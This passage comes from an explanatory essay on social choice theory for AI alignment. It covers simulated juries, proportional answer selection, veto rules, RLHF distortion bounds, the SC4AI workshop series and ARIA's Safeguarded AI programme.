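| Marriage | No. 4 (47%) | No. 4 (41%) | No. 6 (70%) | No. 6 (80%) |
| Witchcraft | No. 3 (63%) | No. 3 (88%) | No. 3 (93%) | No. 3 (81%) |

Plurality, which counts only first choices, and instant runoff disagreed with the other two rules on two of the three questions. When all the jurors came from one century, the four rules agreed in seven of nine cases. The choice of rule therefore mattered most when the jury was most divided, which is when developers would want a vote. The result also depended on which jurors were drawn. Under instant runoff, the most frequent winner on the marriage question won with only 41% of the juries. Freedman prefers instant runoff because it resists clones. Because the experiment involved no real people,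 it shows how the method works but gives little evidence of how often real juries would split this way.

The largest test began as a talk at the workshop series' Paris meeting in February 2026. In *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*, Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues (2026) propose that a chatbot consult simulated people on contentious questions and base its answer on what they say. Consulting thousands for every question would be slow, so the researchers select a few whose answers represent the rest.

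Their selection rule lets people pool equal budgets to buy places for answers. With 100 people and four places, each person has a budget of 1 and a place costs 25. The algorithm gradually lowers the rating at which people count as approving an answer, and selects an answer as soon as its approvers can pay for it. Fifty like-minded people can therefore pay for two places. So that not every answer has to be generated first, a cheaper model predicts where each simulated person's answer would fall on a map of viewpoints, and the algorithm runs on those predictions.

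Kraiczy and colleagues simulated 310 participants in an online discussion of the 2024 US campus protests and 4,567 Reddit users who judge strangers' personal disputes. For every number of places from three to ten, their method met its standard of proportional representation on more prompts than random selection or a common clustering method did. Its success rate fell as the number of places rose, probably because smaller groups then qualify for representation and prediction errors affect small groups more.

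They also prove that a random sample can stand in for a larger population. By their formula, about 9,000 simulated people are enough for eight billion, with ten places and groups allowed to fall short by up to four percentage points. The paper gives this figure for a shortfall of three points, but the formula then requires about 16,000. The guarantee on the quality of answers is also looser. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, a group that agrees on an answer worth 0.97 to all its members may get only one worth about 0.56 to some member.

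Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) ask whether the Habermas Machine's 16 sampled statements are enough to find common ground. The same doubt applies to any system that writes its own candidate answers, since a position the model never produces cannot win the vote.

### Principles as voters, and separate systems

Another design in the position paper treats principles, rather than people, as the voters. Evaluators explain their rankings by saying how well each response satisfies principles from a fixed list. The system learns to rate responses by each principle separately, then learns how to combine those ratings. This records people's reasons, which a comparison alone does not, but someone has to write the list.

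When people disagree deeply, a single AI system for everyone may be the wrong goal. Conitzer and colleagues draw a comparison with a group choosing a restaurant, which can split up when a minority would hate the majority's choice. Countries could train their own systems, or a developer could collect feedback first and then group people by their answers. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) tested this kind of grouping on simulated robot tasks with sparse and noisy feedback. Separate reward models for like-minded groups produced higher social welfare than one model fitted to everyone. Park and colleagues show that using more groups fits each group's members better but leaves less data for each group. A government may also need a single system for all its citizens, and separate systems with competing goals could conflict.

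### Can a fair vote produce bad norms?

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, argue that developers shouldn't align AI to aggregated preferences at all. They cite estimates that about 30% of adults worldwide, and a majority in some countries, think that raising a child properly requires physical punishment. They also cite surveys in which majorities across much of the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa reject homosexuality. A system that represented these populations faithfully would repeat these views. They want developers to pursue competence within limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and to let systems adapt to people's values only within those limits. They answer the objection that a democratic process is legitimate by arguing that a legitimate process can still produce a bad norm.

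That is true, but it doesn't rule out voting. Constitutional democracies restrict what a majority may decide, and a developer can similarly remove unacceptable responses before anyone votes. Kazeev and Phan also leave a wide range of trade-offs, such as growth against conservation, to pluralistic methods. The remaining dispute is over where the limits lie and who sets them. Kazeev and Phan's own limits don't clearly exclude the views that worry them. They say that values such as gender roles have no external benchmark and "must be aggregated", and they test lawfulness by whether authorities apply rules predictably, a test that a cruel law can pass. Some of their survey evidence is also weaker than it looks. Roughly nine in ten respondents in four Arab countries said that getting jobs through connections is common, but that doesn't show that they approve of it.

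Kazeev and Phan's argument is stronger on questions of fact. In the position paper, Conitzer and colleagues expect feedback from more people to be more accurate, and under the right conditions it is. If 101 people judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time, but if each is right only 40% of the time, that falls to about 2%. Kazeev and Phan point to evidence that public misconceptions are systematic and that people reward chatbots for agreeing with them. On questions that people tend to get wrong, a larger or more representative group of evaluators will not help, but weighting evaluators by expertise might, an option Conitzer and colleagues mention.

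### Are preferences and predictions good enough?

A second group of critics objects to using preferences as the input. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argued in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2025) that preferences fail to capture what people value, and that AI systems should follow standards that the affected parties negotiate for each system's role. *Full-Stack Alignment* (December 2025) adds that preference orderings don't separate lasting values from passing wants. Two evaluators may prefer the same answer, one because it is kind and the other because it is short. Their ballots are identical, even though they would disagree about a long, kind answer.

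This criticism applies more to RLHF's bare comparisons than to social choice theory, which also covers approvals, grades and judgements about statements. Treating principles as voters would record the difference between kindness and brevity. Parties who negotiate standards will also sometimes disagree, and they will then need a procedure for reaching a decision, which social choice theorists study. The criticism does apply to the second form of RLCHF, which reduces whatever people said to one number per response.

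The number may be wrong even as a record of preferences. The shop worker's 3 in the earlier example is a guess from age and occupation, not a real shop worker's answer. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, show how overall accuracy can hide such errors. In their hypothetical case, 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group prefer option A. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences still predicts the correct total, 50%. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) likewise finds that predictions can improve on average and still be more accurate for some citizens than for others. Kraiczy and colleagues' guarantee weakens the more the simulated answers differ from those of the people they represent, and their tests don't measure that difference because they treat the simulated answers as the true ones.

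Developers can check predictions by asking a sample of real people and reporting the errors for each group. They can also use the first form of RLCHF, in which a real jury ranks the responses. This costs more, and the reward model still has to generalise to new prompts, but all the ballots come from real people. Asking people also has problems. Conitzer and colleagues cite evidence that people become indecisive when their answers have moral consequences, as in allocating kidneys. They warn that developers could use "corrections" to such answers to remove inconvenient feedback.

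### Who chooses the rule?

Somebody still has to pick the aggregation rule, the population and the options. Park and colleagues' six axioms leave a family of rules to choose from, and Freedman's juries gave different answers under different rules. Even a technical setting can affect which groups are represented. In one of Kraiczy and colleagues' examples, about 80% of simulated people thought that pension fund managers should be allowed to weigh ethical or political factors. With four places, a group needs 25% of the population to be guaranteed one, so the opponents were not entitled to a place. With six places, the threshold would be about 17%, and they could have had one. Kraiczy and colleagues leave the number of places to whoever runs the system.

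Putting the choice to a vote raises the same problem again, because that vote also needs a rule and an electorate. The best reply is that a system without an explicit rule still has a hidden one. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, find such implicit rules in systems from auctions to language models. Critics can at least inspect and contest an explicit rule, but they need access to do so, and none of these schemes requires a company to grant it. Freedman counts it as an advantage that operators can adjust the jury, the candidate answers and the voting rule, but an operator who disliked a result could use the same controls to change it.

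## What followed from the workshop?

The workshop led directly to a mailing list, three more meetings and a publicly funded British project that includes two of the workshop's organisers. Several participants also did research on the same subject, though much of it had begun before the workshop.

### The mailing list and later meetings

The mailing list, Social Choice for AI Ethics and Safety, has been used more for announcements of events, jobs, funding and papers than for debate. It had 37 conversations by June 2026, little more than one a month.

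The organisers attached each later meeting to a larger AI conference. The first took place on 19–20 October 2024 in Santiago de Compostela, Spain, before the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence (ECAI). Heitzig (2024) reported in *Save the date 19+20 October* that about 40 participants had registered by the day before. SC4AI held the next meeting in Detroit in May 2025 at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents, and Eric Pacuit joined the three original organisers for it.

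The third was in Paris on 26 February 2026, as part of the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). *Call for Submissions* (Holliday, 2025) still invited work on RLCHF, but none of the six talks on the preliminary programme has it in the title. Two talks were about language models, one on the simulated-viewpoints system and the other on the proof that larger reward models can still violate unanimity. The others covered approximate versions of Arrow's axioms, fairness in clustering, a philosopher's case "against optimization", and a proposal by Heitzig and Ram Potham for AI agents that gently maximise a measure of long-term human power. That proposal gives an agent a goal rather than merging people's opinions, so it addresses a different question from the one that opened the Berkeley meeting.

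The organisers planned a free half-day meeting for 27 February at one of two Paris universities. *Call for participation* (Heitzig, 2026) lists short introductions to AI safety and to social choice, followed by a talk from Conitzer on a research agenda for the group. More than two years after Berkeley, the organisers still expected an audience that knew only one of the two fields. SC4AI's list of meetings ends with Paris, but it may be out of date, because the page still describes Paris as a future event.

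A related series, the Workshop on Social Choice and Learning Algorithms (SCaLA), has developed over the same period. It covers the overlap between voting and machine learning more generally, and Ben Armstrong helped to organise it in 2024. Mattei (2026), in *Call for Papers*, announced its third meeting for August 2026 in Bremen.

### A project on acceptable risk

On 31 January 2024, less than eight weeks after the workshop, Heitzig told the mailing list about a programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder. The programme's plan already mentioned social choice theory, and its director, David Dalrymple, had expressed an interest in working with the group. Heitzig saw a chance to contribute to AI safety work "that is not RLHF". Saffron Huang replied that Dalrymple had attended a workshop she had organised on AI for institutions.

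The programme, Safeguarded AI, planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that monitors other AI agents. It would check their proposed actions against a mathematical model of, say, a power grid and a specification of what counts as safe. People disagree about how much risk the specification should allow. One group may accept a small chance of a blackout in return for cheaper electricity, while a group that includes hospital patients may not.

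In October 2024 ARIA offered £3.4 million for two to six teams to work on such questions for up to 18 months. In its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), the agency cited the position paper when it asked which social choice mechanisms could best handle irreconcilable differences in people's goals and tolerance of risk. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists six funded teams. The computer scientist Markus Brill leads one of them, Aggregating Safety Preferences for AI Systems (ASPAI). Heitzig and Holliday are on the team with Niclas Boehmer, Paul Goldberg and Davide Grossi.

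### Three reasons to withhold consent

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues), ASPAI's paper of September 2026, is about which options a society should consent to, given what each member will accept. Each person ranks the options and marks those they find acceptable. The result can contain any number of options, including none, and somebody else chooses among them later, so each option that passes has to be defensible by itself.

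They give three reasons to block an option:

- Too few people accept it.
- It comes at the disproportionate expense of a minority.
- A decisively better option exists. In particular, if everyone accepts some options, only those should pass.

A simple approval threshold deals with the first reason but not the second, because it treats scattered mild objections the same as a strong objection shared by one group. For the second, Dong and colleagues adapt the proportional veto core, a voting concept from around 1980. A group can block an option if all its members find it unacceptable and the share of options they all rank above it is larger than the share of the population outside the group.

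Suppose 100 people are choosing among ten options, and 35 of them object to an option that the other 65 accept. The 35 can block it if all of them prefer the same seven or more options to it, because that is more than 65% of the options. It must therefore be eighth or lower on each of their lists. A majority threshold would let it through wherever they ranked it.

The veto core has the opposite weakness. It can pass options that hardly anyone accepts if the objectors don't agree closely enough on what is worse. Dong and colleagues therefore propose a variant in which a group's power to block an option depends on the ratio of its size to the number of people who accept that option. The 35 objectors then count as 35/65, or about 54%, and can block anything they all rank sixth or lower. Small minorities keep roughly proportional power. Once objectors outnumber supporters, the ratio exceeds one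 and they can always block, so no option passes without the support of at least half the population. A final step compares the surviving options in pairs and removes those that are decisively worse.

The researchers tested these rules on five datasets, including 319 cases in which people ranked four AI responses to an ethical prompt and could flag any as unacceptable. In 50 of these cases, a majority threshold passed at least one response that a minority was entitled to block, and in 52 the basic veto core passed one that less than half the group approved. The variant's design prevents both failures, so the test is useful mainly for showing how often the simpler rules fail on real opinions. In 175 cases everyone accepted at least one response, but in most of these the rules without the final step also passed responses that somebody rejected.

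Whoever writes the list of options can get around the veto. If an operator adds ten options that the 35 objectors like even less, the option they ranked eighth of ten becomes eighth of twenty. Only 35% of the options then rank above it, so both versions of the veto fail. This is another case of the clone problem. Dong and colleagues also assume that people report their views honestly.

None of the five datasets covers how much risk people would tolerate, which was the subject of ARIA's call. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) addresses that more directly, and suggests taking medians to set numerical safety thresholds and using multi-winner voting to choose what to measure. Doing both at once with guarantees of fairness is an open problem.

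The programme that ASPAI belongs to has also changed. ARIA cancelled the £18 million part that was to develop the machine learning for the original system, and in May 2026 it redirected the programme towards verification tools and cybersecurity. ARIA said that frontier AI had advanced faster than it expected. The change did not alter the contracts in ASPAI's part of the programme, but the gatekeeper that ASPAI's rules were meant to inform may never be built as planned.

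### How much welfare can comparisons lose?

Paul Gölz and Nika Haghtalab, who both attended the Berkeley workshop, later worked with Kunhe Yang on whether RLHF at least gives people good answers on average. Their paper, *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), measures this with distortion, a concept from voting theory. It assumes that each person gets a benefit between 0 and 1 from each response. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average benefit to the average benefit the method delivers using only comparisons between responses. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 3 means that on some population the method delivers a third of the average benefit that was possible.

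They assume that each person chooses according to a personal Bradley–Terry model. If u(x) and u(y) are the benefits one person gets from two responses, that person prefers x with probability

σ(η × (u(x) − u(y)))

The number η is the Bradley–Terry temperature. (Gölz and colleagues write β, which stood earlier for the strength of reinforcement learning.) When η is small, people choose almost at random, but their chance of choosing the option they prefer exceeds 50% by an amount nearly proportional to how much they care. When η is large, people almost always choose what they prefer, so a slight preference looks much like a strong one, and the worst case therefore gets worse as evaluators become more reliable.

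Take η = 4.6, which means that a person picks a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 in 99% of cases. Suppose 10.5% of people value response A at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 89.5% value A at 0 and every other response at 0.05. A gives an average benefit of about 0.105 and each of the others about 0.045, yet every comparison between any two responses splits 50:50. If each person supplies one comparison, the data contain no clue that A is special, however many people take part. With a long list of responses, any method will probably miss A and deliver less than half the benefit it could have. Gölz and colleagues prove that the unavoidable distortion is

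(η / 2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

which is close to η/2 when η is large. If people supply several comparisons each, the same limit holds for any method that gives no more than an equal share of probability to a response that loses to every other by a majority. RLHF is such a method.

Without any limit on how far training can move the language model, RLHF ends up always giving the response with the highest Borda score. Its distortion is then worse than the unavoidable level, but at most the square of it. These figures follow from the two formulas:

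| Chance of picking a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | η | Unavoidable distortion | Upper limit for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.21 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.37 | 1.89 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 3.46 | 11.97 |

The result also applies to public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which fit the same formula to users' votes between chatbots, so the top-ranked chatbot may be less useful on average than one ranked lower.

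But developers limit how far training can move the model from its starting point, which makes the guarantee much worse. In one example, η is still 4.6, and 95% of people value response C at 1, A at 0.22 and B at 0, while the other 5% value only B. Nearly all the comparisons involve C. A wins about 5.1% of its comparisons with C, and B wins about 5.9%, because its few supporters nearly always choose it. B therefore gets the higher score, although about 70% of people would choose A over B and A gives about four times the average benefit. This does no harm if the model can learn to answer C. But if the starting model almost never produces C, the limit restricts it to A and B, and RLHF trains it to answer B. In the worst case, RLHF's distortion grows exponentially with η. If developers choose the pairs in a correlated way, so that some responses are mostly compared with particular others, the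 distortion can be arbitrarily large.

### Why Nash learning reaches the limit

Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced in December 2023, does not use a reward model. It treats training as a game in which two players each choose a lottery over responses, and a player's payoff is the margin by which people prefer its responses to the other's. At equilibrium, neither player can gain by switching lotteries. With no limit on how far training can move the model from its starting point, the equilibrium strategy is a maximal lottery, like the mix of A, B and C that no option could beat on the 23 ballots.

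Gölz and colleagues' proof that this method has the lowest possible distortion is short. The curve σ is steepest at zero, where its slope is L = 1/4. Its average slope between 0 and η is ℓ = (σ(η) − 1/2) / η, which is smaller. Since the curve always lies between lines with these two slopes, the share of people who prefer x to y satisfies

p(x, y) − 1/2 ≤ η × (L × average benefit of x − ℓ × average benefit of y)

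The equilibrium lottery wins at least half the time, on average, against every rival the developer allows. One of those rivals is the lottery with the highest average benefit. Putting the equilibrium lottery in place of x and the best lottery in place of y makes the left side at least zero, so

best average benefit / average benefit of Nash learning ≤ L / ℓ

and L/ℓ is exactly the unavoidable distortion. The argument still works when training must keep the model close to its starting point, because both players face the same restriction. RLHF has no such protection. Its favourite has a good record against the average rival but may do badly against the best one, so the proof for RLHF has to use the inequality twice, which squares the loss.

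This guarantee covers the worst case, and RLHF may do as well or better on ordinary data. It applies to one prompt at a time and doesn't address generalising to new ones. Because it concerns average benefit, a method can meet it while serving a minority badly. Halpern and colleagues add that exact copies of a response don't affect a maximal lottery but near-copies can. They also describe a way past the limit. Under some structural conditions, two comparisons from each person reveal enough about how preferences vary to optimise for average benefit or for a more egalitarian goal.

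*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, October 2026) extended the guarantee to groups. A chatbot with information about its users can give them different lotteries, but the groups overlap, and 20 overlapping groups can produce over a million combinations. The paper's algorithm keeps one lottery for each group, blends those of the groups a user belongs to, and updates them after that user's single comparison. Each group then gets the same worst-case bound, measured against the best single lottery for that group. If nearly all of a group's members share a favourite that the model is free to give, the distortion approaches 1.

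They tested the algorithm on one simulated comparison per person, based on people's ratings of four coffees. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning. Coffee is an easy case because people don't mind if others drink a different one. The method helps less when people disagree about what a chatbot should tell everyone, and it requires the developer to know which groups a user belongs to.

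### Public input and the AI companies

Two participants had been collecting public views since before the workshop, so their projects did not grow out of it. Both projects used an explicit rule to combine those views. In Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 experiment by Huang's organisation and Anthropic, members of the public proposed statements and voted on them. The researchers favoured statements with support across opinion groups by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement. A statement with 60% support in both of two groups scores 0.36, while one with 90% in one group and 20% in the other scores 0.18. MH Tessler's Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers described in *Science* in 2024, predicts how each member of a small group would rank a set of draft statements. It then picks a winner with the Schulze method, an election rule that resists clones (near-identical options).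 Study participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time.

The companies have adopted less of this in their products. In 2024, Anthropic added a principle on disability from the public exercise to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. In 2025, OpenAI surveyed about a thousand people on how its models should behave and, in response, changed parts of its Model Spec, which describes the intended behavior. In both cases, staff decided what to adopt. Neither company is known to use a stated rule for aggregating people's views when it writes its models' principles.

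### How much did the workshop cause?

The dates show that the Berkeley workshop did not start the field. Ge and colleagues had begun their work on axioms three months before it, and they cite nine papers in what they call "a slew of independent, concurrent papers" linking social choice and RLHF, most of them from early 2024. Abhilash Mishra had published a paper on AI alignment and social choice in October 2023. The Nash learning paper by Munos and colleagues and the paper that restated the Borda result for RLHF both appeared in the same month as the workshop. ARIA's plan mentioned social choice before the position paper existed.

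The workshop's link to the distortion theorem is also loose. Two of the theorem's three authors attended, and their paper cites the position paper, but their acknowledgements don't mention the workshop. They credit Dai and Fleisig, who did not attend, with an earlier call to study distortion in alignment.

ARIA used the position paper to explain what kind of research it wanted to fund, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites it. The workshop series also gave people a place to present new work, including some who were not at Berkeley. Sonja Kraiczy, one of these newcomers, co-authored two of the six papers on the Paris programme and then ASPAI's paper on consent. Without the Berkeley workshop, the main theorems would probably still exist, but the position paper would not, and ASPAI would probably have had a different team.
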